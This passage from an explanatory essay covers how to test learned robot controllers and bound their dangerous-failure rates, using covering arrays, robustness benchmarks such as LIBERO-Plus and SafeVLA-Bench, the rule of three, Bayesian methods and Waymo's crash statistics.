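| 8 | Glare | Dusty | Absent | Shiny |
| 9 | Glare | Wet | Standing | Plain |

There are 81 possible combinations, but these nine tests include all 54 pairs of levels, each exactly once. For example, the robot meets a wet floor in dim light in test 6, a kneeling person on a wet floor in test 3, and a kneeling person in dim light in test 5. No test combines all three conditions, so a robot that is dangerous only when they coincide will pass all nine.

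The savings are very large for longer lists. Twenty-five tests can cover every pair of levels among six factors with five levels each. To cover 36 such factors, a tester can arrange them in a grid of six rows and six columns and run the 25 tests twice. In the first run, factors in the same row share a level, and in the second, factors in the same column do. Any two factors differ in their row or their column, so at least one run covers every pair of their levels. Fifty tests are therefore enough for the company's 20 factors, well below the simple argument's upper bound of 208.

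### Does the finding about software apply to learned controllers?

Choosing a strength means guessing how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure. The usual justification for a low number is a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004), which examined failure reports from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two conditions were enough to trigger 70 to 97 per cent of the failures, depending on the system, and no failure needed more than six.

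This is encouraging for anyone testing conventional software, but the data include only failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed. A failure that requires nine conditions may not have happened yet, or may have happened once and never been diagnosed.

The finding makes sense for programs because people write them with explicit branches. A program may crash only when a file is empty, the disk is full and the user has no password, but programmers rarely write a branch that depends on ten such conditions. A learned controller has no such branches and combines the effects of thousands of inputs, so many slightly unfavourable conditions could add up until the robot fails to detect a person.

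A failure that involves many factors can still be easy to find. Suppose one of the five levels of each factor is unfavourable, and the robot fails whenever at least eight of the 20 factors are at that level. None of the NIST failures involved as many as eight factors. But there are 125,970 ways to choose eight factors out of 20, and about 3 per cent of trials with random levels would trigger the failure.

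Failures that occur only in a narrow range of conditions are harder to find. A tester who divides brightness into five ranges assumes that the robot behaves much the same throughout each one. The National Academies said that some learning methods do not reliably meet this smoothness assumption. A robot could work at 40 lux and at 60 lux but fail at 50 because of the way a particular shadow falls, and a covering array would still count "dim" as tested.

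There is some evidence that a stronger disturbance does not always lower a robot policy's success rate. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) gives success rates for GR00T-N1.7, an NVIDIA policy, at three levels of each disturbance. As the camera moved further from its usual position, success fell from 63 to 46 to 29 per cent, but as distracting objects increased, it rose from 72 to 78.5 to 81.5 per cent. The figures come in half-point steps, which suggests about 200 runs each, so some of the smaller reversals could easily be chance. The rise with distracting objects is a little harder to dismiss. Testers who try only the harshest level, assuming the policy will do at least as well at milder ones, risk missing failures there.

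The number of trials of each combination also matters. A conventional program given the same inputs normally fails in the same way each time, but a robot may behave differently in two trials with the same listed conditions because the box sits a centimetre further to the left in one of them. If the robot fails in 2 per cent of trials under some combination, a single trial of that combination has a 98 per cent chance of missing the failure.

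A covering array also covers only the factors that testers have listed. If the controller has learned to recognise people by their reflective vests, and the testers always wear vests, tests of every six-way combination of the listed factors could pass even though the controller would miss someone without a vest. The NIST finding therefore gives testers a reason to try pairs and triples first, but they can't assume that failures in learned controllers involve at most six factors.

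### How robot policies react to changed conditions

Most of the direct evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated set of tabletop tasks for a robot arm, on which many vision-language-action policies succeed more than 95 per cent of the time. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten such policies and changed one of seven factors at a time. These are the success rates, in per cent, for four of the policies:

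| Changed factor | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 66.4 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting position | 37.2 | 6.6 | 24.8 | 50.3 |
| Wording of instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| Light | 85.8 | 79.6 | 73.0 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 67.7 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 75.8 | 25.3 |
| Layout of objects | 77.1 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 34.3 |

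A success rate above 90 per cent under standard conditions is weak evidence of how well a robot will perform after somebody knocks the camera. The policies also have different weaknesses, so a company can't take its list of important factors from tests of another robot.

The drops are partly due to how far the researchers pushed each factor. They call the changes modest, but some moved the camera to twice its normal distance or swung it far round the table. They then turned the experiment into a benchmark by generating 14,000 candidate tasks and discarding those that all or most of the policies solved. The remaining 10,030 tasks are useful for comparing policies, but a success rate on them is not an estimate of how often a robot would succeed in any real building.

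Changing the wording of instructions did relatively little damage, but this result is misleading because the policies were largely ignoring the words. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on one group of tasks barely changed when they gave it no instruction at all. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, the policies' success rates fell almost to zero. Told to pick up the butter, for example, the robot still picked up the alphabet soup. This could matter a great deal for a warehouse robot, which might also ignore an instruction to stop. A tester who varies the wording should therefore include instructions that require the robot to do something different.

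The result for lighting also has a simple explanation. Several of the policies use a second camera on the robot's wrist, close to the object. With the main camera's image completely black, three policies still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of runs. A wrist camera may be enough for gripping a can, but it would be poor at detecting someone approaching from the side.

Policies have improved on these tests. The best of the ten original policies solved 69.6 per cent of the benchmark. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a newer policy, ABot-M0, solved 80 per cent without extra training for the changed conditions, compared with 96.75 per cent of the standard tasks. Each changed condition was tested once.

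Fei and colleagues also tried training on varied conditions as a remedy. They collected more than 20,000 successful runs with different cameras, lights, backgrounds, wording, image noise and extra objects, and used them to train OpenVLA-OFT further. Success with changed camera viewpoints rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. With changed starting positions, which the new training data did not include, it rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent. If developers train on the same factors that testers vary, a high score may show that the robot handles those factors better but give very little evidence about how it handles others.

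### Do two changes make things worse than one?

If a robot handles changes in two factors together about as well as it handles the harder one alone, testers can study one factor at a time and worry less about combinations. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) found some support for this in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*. In simulation, they tested all 21 pairs of seven factors on three tasks. For 16 pairs, the success rate was within 6 per cent of the rate for the harder factor alone. Two of the other five pairs were easier than the harder factor alone.

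A real robot that picked objects from a cabinet top succeeded 91.7 per cent of the time under familiar conditions and 52.8 per cent of the time with a new table texture. Adding a new background to the new texture seemed to make little difference (55.6 per cent), as did adding new distracting objects instead (50 per cent).

The real-robot figures are weaker evidence than they look. The test plan implies about 36 trials for each condition, in which case these rates correspond to 19, 20 and 18 successes. To see whether two changes compound, it helps to work out what would happen if each one reduced success by the same proportion whether or not the other was present:

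> success with both = (success with A × success with B) / success with neither

With distracting objects alone, the robot succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. The formula predicts 46 per cent success with the new texture and distracting objects together, or about 17 successes in 36 attempts. The robot succeeded in 18. The experiment is too small to show whether the changes compound.

The simulated results rest on many more runs, but they have a similar problem. If the milder change alone reduces performance by only a few per cent, the formula also predicts a result within 6 per cent of that for the harder change alone. Xie and colleagues had trained their simulated policies in deliberately varied environments. With 100 training environments, any single change reduced performance by less than ten percentage points, so the losses being combined were often small.

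Fei and colleagues got a very different result. They tested OpenVLA-OFT on all 15 pairs of six factors, with 2,000 runs per condition. Every pair was worse than its harder factor alone, by between 18 and 51 per cent. A selection of the pairs, with the formula applied to their figures, shows that simple proportional losses don't explain all of this:

| Changed together | Harder factor alone (%) | Formula's prediction (%) | Measured (%) |
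|---|---|---|---|
| Light and background | 82.1 | 72.5 | 67.1 |
| Light and layout | 71.8 | 60.7 | 57.2 |
| Camera and background | 57.3 | 50.6 | 37.7 |
| Camera and image noise | 57.3 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Starting position and image noise | 39.1 | 28.8 | 22.2 |
| Starting position and camera | 39.1 | 23.1 | 19.1 |

All 15 pairs fell below the prediction, and the shortfall was statistically significant for 12 of them by the researchers' own test. Changing the background, for example, was the least harmful of the six changes on its own, yet it removed about a third of the successes that remained after the camera had moved. A tester who had dropped it from the list after the single-factor tests would have missed this effect.

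These two studies need not contradict each other. They used different policies and tasks, and the changes in *LIBERO-Plus* each harmed performance far more on their own. Changes may compound mainly when they take a policy well beyond its training data, and varied training may reduce the effect. This is a guess, and a company would have to check it on its own robot. For now, the cautious choice is to test changes in pairs.

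Neither study tried three changes at once, so there is no robot equivalent of the NIST data on how many conditions a failure requires. Both also counted unfinished tasks, which may follow a different pattern from failures that hurt people. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark that measures safety directly, finds that changes to the scene or the camera image reduce safety far more than ordinary rewording does. This roughly matches the pattern for task success.

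### What counts as a pass

Good test conditions are of little use if the testers record the wrong thing. Wan and colleagues describe how LIBERO scores a run by its final state. If the bowl is on the plate at the end, the run passes, even if the arm hit something on the way.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measured how much this hides. They ran 18 policies on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, without changing the tasks or the original definition of success. They recorded what happened during each run and checked it against up to eight limits. A run was unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, or the robot pushed an unrelated object more than 5 millimetres or tilted an object it was carrying more than 15 degrees. Limits applied only where they made sense, so the robot could tilt a bottle it had to put in a wine rack.

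Fifteen of the LIBERO policies had success rates above 90 per cent, but between 18 and 28 per cent of their runs were unsafe. In the kitchens, between 38 and 56 per cent of each policy's successful runs broke at least one limit. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate there, at 81.9 per cent, but ranked sixth of nine for safety. Among five policies tested under the same conditions, success rates ranged from 43.1 to 81.9 per cent, while the share of safe runs stayed at about half.

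Success and safety are related. Across 18,000 runs, which excluded five of the kitchen policies, 58 per cent of the failures broke a limit, compared with 22 per cent of the successes, so making a robot more competent may well remove some dangerous behaviour. But anyone who looked only at the success rate would miss the 3,324 unsafe successes in those runs.

A yes-or-no safety limit hides something as well, because it treats a force of 201 newtons like one of 500. Fan and colleagues therefore score how far each run exceeds its limits:

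> severity = (measured value − limit) / (severe value − limit), but never less than 0 or more than 1

The severe value for contact force is set at 400 newtons, so 201 newtons scores 0.005 and 500 newtons scores 1. Each run gets the score of its worst violation. π0 had the fewest unsafe successes in the kitchens, at 12.3 per cent of runs, but the worst average severity of the nine.

The percentages depend heavily on the limits. Raising the force limit from 200 to 500 newtons increased the average share of safe runs on LIBERO from 78 to 87 per cent, and lowering it to 100 newtons reduced the share to 61 per cent. Many of the force violations lasted for a single control step, a twentieth of a second, and a simulator can get the force of such brief contacts wrong. With these single-step violations excluded, the 15 successful policies still had between 10 and 22 per cent unsafe runs. In one kitchen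 task, every successful run of every policy broke a limit, so perhaps the task can't be done within the limits. In a small trial on a real arm, four of the 26 successful runs were unsafe, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to simulators.

None of these figures is the rate of dangerous failures that the warehouse company needs. The simulated scenes contained no people, and pushing a salt shaker 6 millimetres would not injure anyone. The company can use the study's method of setting limits in advance and checking them in every trial, including the successful ones.

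Testing should still measure the success rate, because a robot that never moves would stay within most safety limits. Fan and colleagues found that hardly any of their policies looked safe only because they did little. They also showed that the safety measurements can be used to improve a robot. When they trained one policy to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones from the same starting point, its share of safe runs rose from 85 to an average of 90.8 per cent, while its success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 per cent.

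### Where to get the conditions

A company with a limited number of trials could sample their conditions at random from the operational profile. These trials give a direct estimate of how often the robot will fail at work, but most of them repeat ordinary situations, and they can easily miss a combination that occurs once in a million tasks. If the company instead gave every level of every factor the same chance of being chosen, it would test many more unusual combinations, but the failure rate in those trials would no longer estimate the failure rate in the warehouse.

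A covering array guarantees that the trials include every pair or triple on the list, which random sampling can't guarantee with so few tests. But it misses whatever isn't on the list, and it usually specifies how a trial starts, with little about the order of events. The Tempe crash depended on a sequence of changing labels over five seconds. A table with columns for darkness, a bicycle and a pedestrian might have produced a test with all three without reproducing that sequence.

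Scenario-based testing deals with order and timing. The tester writes a short script, such as a picker stepping out from behind a cart just as the robot turns into the aisle with a box raised, and then varies the speeds and distances. This is probably the best way to test the situations that a hazard analysis identifies. But someone has to imagine the script, and the robot's designers tend to imagine the situations they designed it for. Software can help by searching for failures in simulation, though it can only find those the simulator can represent.

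Testers can base scripts on real incidents instead of inventing them. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash is a good model because it varied the pedestrian's movements, whereas Uber's replay repeated the exact event. But a new type of robot has hardly any incidents to draw on, and tests based on incidents always come after someone has been hurt or has narrowly avoided it.

For the warehouse robot, I expect a mixture to work best: arrays that cover pairs and triples of conditions in the real building, scripted tests of the situations that worry the safety team, and a large random sample from the operational profile. The company should count the random trials separately, because it can't estimate the fleet's failure rate from trials it chose for their difficulty.

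## What a million passed trials show about the failure rate

Suppose the warehouse company drew the conditions for all its million trials at random from the operational profile and saw no dangerous failures. The robot may be extremely safe, or it may have been lucky. The company can't tell which, but it can work out how high the robot's rate of dangerous failures could be while still leaving a reasonable chance of seeing none in a million trials.

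### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the robot fails dangerously in any one trial. It gets through one trial safely with probability 1 − p, and through N trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. At 95 per cent confidence, the company can rule out every value of p that would have given a clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest value it can't rule out is the solution of this equation:

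> (1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Fifty clean trials leave failure rates of up to 5.8 per cent open. A robot that fails dangerously once in every 20 trials would pass 50 in a row about one time in 13, so a demonstration of that length is very weak evidence of safety. A million clean trials leave rates of up to three in a million open. That sounds far better, but the company plans to do two million tasks a day:

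| Unit | Highest rate left open by the trials | The company's target |
|---|---|---|
| Per one-minute task | 3 in a million | 1 in 60 million |
| Per hour of operation | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, or one in about 5,600 hours | One in a million hours |
| Across the fleet | 6 a day | One a month |

The six failures a day are an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower or even zero. But the company wanted to announce that its robot meets the target, and for that it would need three million failure-free hours, or 180 million trials, which is 180 times as many as it has run. A hundred robots working day and night would take almost three and a half years to do this. The planned fleet would accumulate the same hours in 90 days, but while working among the customers' staff.

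These figures also assume that the trials produced no dangerous failures. One failure would raise the limit from 3/N to about 4.7/N, and two would raise it to about 6.3/N. A company could make its results look better by choosing a lower confidence level. At 50 per cent confidence, the limit with no failures is 0.7/N, so the same claim needs less than a quarter as many trials.

Probability is the right measure even for a controller that always responds to the same input in the same way. Littlewood (2000) points out in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that nobody knows when an input that triggers a program's fault will next arrive. For the warehouse robot, p is the chance that conditions in the next task will make it behave dangerously.

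### Targets that testing can't reach

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is about one failure in ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could establish such a rate by running the software and counting failures.

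They called rates between one in a thousand and one in ten million per hour "moderate reliability". The warehouse company's target falls within this range, so demonstrating it is expensive but not unreasonable.

Developers can use a reliability growth model to extrapolate how failures become rarer as they test a system and fix its faults, but reaching a very low failure rate can still take too long. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an experimental program whose probability of failure per input had fallen from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent by the time testers had removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years, because testers can detect a bug only when it causes a failure, and this one would hardly ever do so.

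Littlewood points out that, even for less demanding targets, the latest fix may have introduced a new fault, and earlier results put no limit on how much harm it could do. His cautious answer is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free operation since the last fix. If the warehouse company had retrained its controller after 600,000 trials, it could count only the last 400,000, and the limit on the failure rate would rise to 7.5 in a million.

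Another way to see how little a clean record promises is to ask how long it is likely to last. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, a fellow researcher at City University in London, showed in 1993 that a system which has run for t hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another t hours. Their argument is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, which describes what someone believes about the failure rate before testing, and updates it with the results. With a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible, the calculation gives:

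> probability of no failure in the next s hours = t / (t + s)

The formula also applies to trials. After a million trials without a dangerous failure, the robot has an even chance of completing another million without one. The fleet would run that many in half a day. The chance of no dangerous failure is one in three for the fleet's first day and one in 15 for its first week.

Testing driverless cars presents the same difficulty. In the United States, human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. The rule of three gives this figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles.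 A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

Kalra and Paddock found that estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than just showing that it lies below a limit, would require enough driving to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that is 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. They concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving before releasing the cars.

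### Counting what the engineers already know

A flat prior makes a failure rate between 1 and 2 per cent ten thousand times more likely than one below one in a million, so it is less neutral than it looks. The company's engineers could reasonably object that the prior should take into account their careful design, their tests in simulation and the robot's separate safety controller.

In an ordinary Bayesian calculation, an assessor has to state a prior, which is how likely each possible failure rate is before testing. Nobody knows this in such detail, and when testing produces no failures, the invented details can determine the result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, propose conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less detail. An assessor might state only that they are 90 per cent confident that the developers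 have met their engineering goal. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

For a clean record, the least favourable prior is easy to describe. It puts the whole 90 per cent exactly at the engineering goal, although the system might be better than that. It puts the other 10 per cent just above the limit that the assessor wants to rule out, because a system that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind to expose by testing. If ε is the engineering goal, θ is the initial confidence that the developers have met it, and L is the limit, then after n clean miles:

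> confidence that the rate is at most L = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − L)^n]

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the question that Kalra and Paddock asked. They suppose that a developer aims to make its cars a hundred times safer than human drivers, and calculate how many miles the cars must drive without a death to give 95 per cent confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that the developer has met its goal needs 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts out only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

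The 95 per cent confidence here is the probability that the system is acceptable, given what the assessor believed beforehand, whereas in the rule of three it describes how rarely an unacceptable system would pass.

The same formula shows what the prior contributes in the case of the warehouse robot. Suppose that the engineers aimed for one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, a hundred times better than the target, and that an assessor is 90 per cent confident they succeeded. The company would then need about 45 million clean trials instead of 180 million. But the million trials it has run would raise the assessor's confidence that the robot meets the target from 90 per cent to only about 90.1 per cent. Nearly all the confidence would come from the initial judgement, so somebody has to examine the basis for that judgement.

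Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults. Engineers may have such a record for simple protective devices that stop a machine, but hardly anyone has one for learned controllers. The company could therefore base its argument on its conventional safety controller, provided this controller can detect the dangerous situations the learned one creates. The company could not justify 90 per cent just by saying that the developers were careful.

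The method also can't support a claim that the failure rate is lower than the engineering goal, however much failure-free testing is done, because the assessor has expressed no belief about rates below that goal. When failures do occur, the method can require much more testing than other approaches. In one example with 43 deaths, it required 10 to 20 times as many miles. This is probably appropriate, since the deaths would be evidence against the assessor's initial optimism.

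### Trials that repeat one another

The rule of three assumes that the result of one trial doesn't help predict the result of another. Robot trials often violate this assumption. Suppose the company built 1,000 arrangements of shelves, lamps and boxes, and ran each one 1,000 times. If the robot tends to do the same thing whenever it meets the same arrangement, the other 999 runs of each arrangement add very little. In the extreme case, the company has tested 1,000 situations rather than a million, and can only conclude that fewer than three arrangements in 1,000 are dangerous.

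Real trials usually fall between these extremes, because boxes and people move a little each time. The company could find out where its trials fall by checking whether near misses, which are more common than failures, cluster in particular arrangements. If they do, it should treat the million trials as a smaller number of independent trials.

Dependence also matters after deployment. A leaking roof could put 50 robots in the same dangerous condition on the same afternoon, and if they all run the same model, they could all fail. An average of six failures a day could then come from several weeks with few or no failures followed by one day with many, and during those weeks the robots would seem safer than they are.

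The calculation also assumes the robot stays the same. Zhao and colleagues discuss one argument for using a constant rate even while a car's learned software changes. If a simpler protective system prevents nearly all the accidents the learned software would otherwise cause, the overall rate may stay roughly constant. They offer this only as a first approximation, since a new version could fail in ways the protective system doesn't catch.

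### When real use differs from the tests

The most serious errors can come from the operational profile. Suppose that one combination of conditions, such as a kneeling worker on a wet floor in dim light, occurred on average once in a million test trials, and that the robot behaves dangerously in half of these cases. The probability that a million trials produce no such failure is:

> (1 − 0.0000005)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

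The company would therefore have a 61 per cent chance of never seeing the problem. If the customers' warehouses had the same profile as the tests, the fleet would have about one such failure a day. But suppose the testers worked in a new building with a sound roof, while the customers' pickers kneel all day beside loading doors that let in the rain, so that the combination occurs once in 10,000 tasks. The fleet would then encounter it 200 times a day and fail dangerously about 100 times.

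This is far above the limit of six a day. The company's arithmetic was correct, but the limit applied only to a building like the one where it ran the tests.

The company could partly protect itself by comparing the two profiles. If it could show that no combination is more than 100 times as common in real use as it was in the tests, the overall failure rate could be at most 100 times higher. The limit would become 300 in a million tasks, or 600 dangerous failures a day. This conclusion would be valid but useless for the company's announcement. If some condition in real use never occurred in the tests, even this limit no longer holds.

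Testers sometimes make rare conditions more common in their tests and correct for it afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. The correction works only if they know how often each condition occurs in real use.

The computerised protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England shuts down the reactor in an emergency. The original requirement was that it fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood describes how engineers tested the software intensively before licensing, but the tests did not statistically represent the demands the system would meet in use, so the assessors could not calculate a failure rate directly from the results. They considered the tests together with an analysis of the code and evidence about how the developers had worked, and were prepared to claim only that the system would fail at most once in 1,000 demands. This weaker claim turned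 out to be enough for the plant as a whole.

A warehouse robot's profile is harder to assess than that of a protection system, which receives a limited set of measurements from a reactor with well-understood physics. The robot's profile includes what people wear, where they leave things and how they react to the robot. It can change even if the robot and the building stay the same, because staff may keep their distance in the first week and squeeze past the robot by the tenth.

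### Conditions that have not come up yet

The company can at least estimate how often the robot will meet something new. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes during the war. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind that nobody has seen so far:

> chance of something new ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of observations

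We can see why this works by taking one trial out of the log. Its conditions will be missing from the remaining trials only if they occurred exactly once. The share of trials whose conditions occurred only once therefore shows how often a trial differs from all the others, and the next trial should be about as likely to have new conditions.

Suppose the company sorts its million trials by floor, lighting and what the nearest person was doing, and 5,000 combinations occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next trial has a new combination is then 5,000 in a million, or 0.5 per cent. At that rate, the fleet would meet combinations that never occurred in the trials about 10,000 times a day.

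The robot may be safe in those cases, but the company knows little about them. By the rule of three, a million clean trials can't rule out an overall failure rate of three in a million. If all those failures came from the estimated 0.5 per cent of cases that are unseen, the robot would fail dangerously in about one of every 1,700 new situations.

The estimate depends on how finely the company sorts its trials. If it sorts them by all 20 factors, almost every trial could be unique and the estimate could approach 100 per cent. If it sorts them by a single factor, such as whether the floor is wet or dry, the estimate would be zero. Neither estimate is useful, so the company has to choose categories within which it has some reason to expect the robot to behave similarly. That expectation is the smoothness assumption, which learned controllers don't always satisfy.

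Like a covering array, Good and Turing's method can't account for factors that nobody recorded. It also assumes that future tasks come from the same profile as the trials. If a customer opens a refrigerated hall where the robots' cameras fog up, new conditions will appear much faster than the rate estimated from the old log.

### Many rare causes

Developers usually find and remove the cause of each failure, so a high failure rate at the start of testing need not worry them. How well this works depends on whether the failures have a few common causes or many rare ones.

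Two hypothetical robots each fail dangerously once in 10,000 tasks. Robot A's failures have ten possible causes, each occurring once in 100,000 tasks. Robot B's failures have 100,000 possible causes, each occurring once in a billion tasks. The company runs a million trials with each robot and perfectly corrects every cause the first time it appears.

Testing will almost certainly find all ten of robot A's dangerous conditions, and the robot will then be safe. Robot B will fail about 100 times, and the company will correct 100 causes, which leaves 99,900. Although the company will have fixed ten times as many faults in robot B as in robot A, robot B's failure rate will have fallen by only 0.1 per cent, and a fleet of these robots would still have about 200 dangerous failures a day.

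Philip Koopman, who with Michael Wagner wrote the 2016 paper on testing driverless cars, has argued that roads may resemble robot B. A distribution has a heavy tail when rare events make up a large share of the total. If surprises on the road have a heavy tail, he argues, a developer that drives until something fails, fixes it and drives on may never reach an acceptable level of safety. The car would also have to cope with situations nobody had foreseen, or at least recognise when it was in one.

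Developers can look for signs of a heavy tail in their own records, but only if those records include failures. Robot A's failures would normally stop within the first few hundred thousand trials, while robot B would keep failing for new reasons at the same rate.

Figures from nine IBM software products, which Littlewood reproduces, show that many rare faults can together cause few failures. About a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only once in about 5,000 years of running. Multiplying the number of faults in each class by how often they appeared shows that, in the first product listed, this rarest third caused less than 1 per cent of failures. The most frequent class contained 0.7 per cent of the faults and caused about 40 per cent of failures. Fixing the common faults would therefore have prevented most of the failures.

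Warehouses may resemble the IBM products more than they resemble robot B, but developers would need data to establish this. Even a small share of rare failures matters when the target is one failure in 60 million tasks. People and buildings also keep changing, so new causes of failure can appear while developers are still removing the old ones.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Driverless cars now provide the largest public record of a learned robot working among people. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo (2026) reported on more than 220 million miles without a human driver through March 2026. The next release, on Waymo's safety data page, extends the record to 271.3 million miles through June, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

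We can estimate from the published reductions how many crashes Waymo's cars had and how many human drivers would have had over the same distance. The intervals below use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates, and treat the human rate as known exactly.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
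| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

Luck can't plausibly explain differences this large. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, so a few hundred million miles are plenty for a comparison. Even the result for serious injuries is convincing, although it is based on only about three crashes, because at the human rate there would have been 58.

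The results are less informative when Waymo divides them by city. It lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, where it had none. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance, so the rule of three gives an upper limit for Waymo of 30 per cent of the human rate. In Atlanta they would have had about two, which gives an upper limit of one and a half times the human rate. When Waymo highlighted the absence of serious-injury crashes in Atlanta in its June release, the expected number was only 1.2, so an average human driver would have had a 30 per cent chance of having none over the same distance.

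The reduction in crashes also varies by type. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 crashes with injuries, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. For rear-end collisions, the figures were 88 and 169. Much of the remaining risk therefore involves rear-end collisions, and a car has limited ability to prevent another driver from hitting it from behind.

### How fair is the comparison?

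The statistical intervals don't cover errors in the human benchmark, which could be larger than the statistical error. Many drivers never report their crashes to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human figures on the assumption that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82, which is still large but falls outside the interval in the table. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate the reductions slightly.

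Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for where it drives, because people crash more often in dense parts of a city. It doesn't have the data to adjust for time of day. For serious injuries it relies on police reports, and it puts a crash in an "unknown" category if it can't get the report in time. A few recent serious crashes could therefore be missing from the count, which would matter when the count is only three.

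Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet, which includes old cars and distracted drivers. They argue that this mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on road safety as it is now, so the average driver is the right comparison. It also cites a study it did with the insurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. This addresses much of the objection about old cars, but not the one about distracted drivers.

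Waymo's record also departs from the assumptions behind the simple calculations. It combines every version of the software since the service began, including some that were later recalled, so it is an average over several systems. Waymo says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for each one. The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Within those limits, Waymo's profile problem is smaller than the warehouse company's because its data come from the service itself, not a test site.

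### Deaths

Waymo's total at the end of June was just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. At more than four million miles a week, its cars should have passed that distance in July. This does not show that they are at least as safe as human drivers when it comes to deaths.

The RAND figure assumes no deaths. Federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026, summarised in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, include one. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. Human statistics include deaths regardless of who was to blame, so a fair comparison must count this one, even though few people would blame the Waymo. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

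The RAND benchmark is also wrong for this purpose, because it covers all American roads and vehicles, including freeways and motorcycles. Waymo advises against using national averages. It says it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes in the areas where it operates, and for now it counts deaths together with serious injuries. At its present pace, Waymo would need about 40 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles required to estimate a death rate similar to human drivers' to within 20 per cent.

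The low number of serious injuries is some evidence that deaths are rare too, since many of the same things cause both. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The simulation results are encouraging but indirect, because they concern crashes that human drivers cause, and a driverless car might kill people in ways that a human driver would not.

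### An outside check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made their own comparison in *Rise of the machines*, using federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Companies operating driverless cars had to report even trivial contacts that human drivers would never report, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. They accepted a judgement when two of the three agreed, and discussed the remaining cases.

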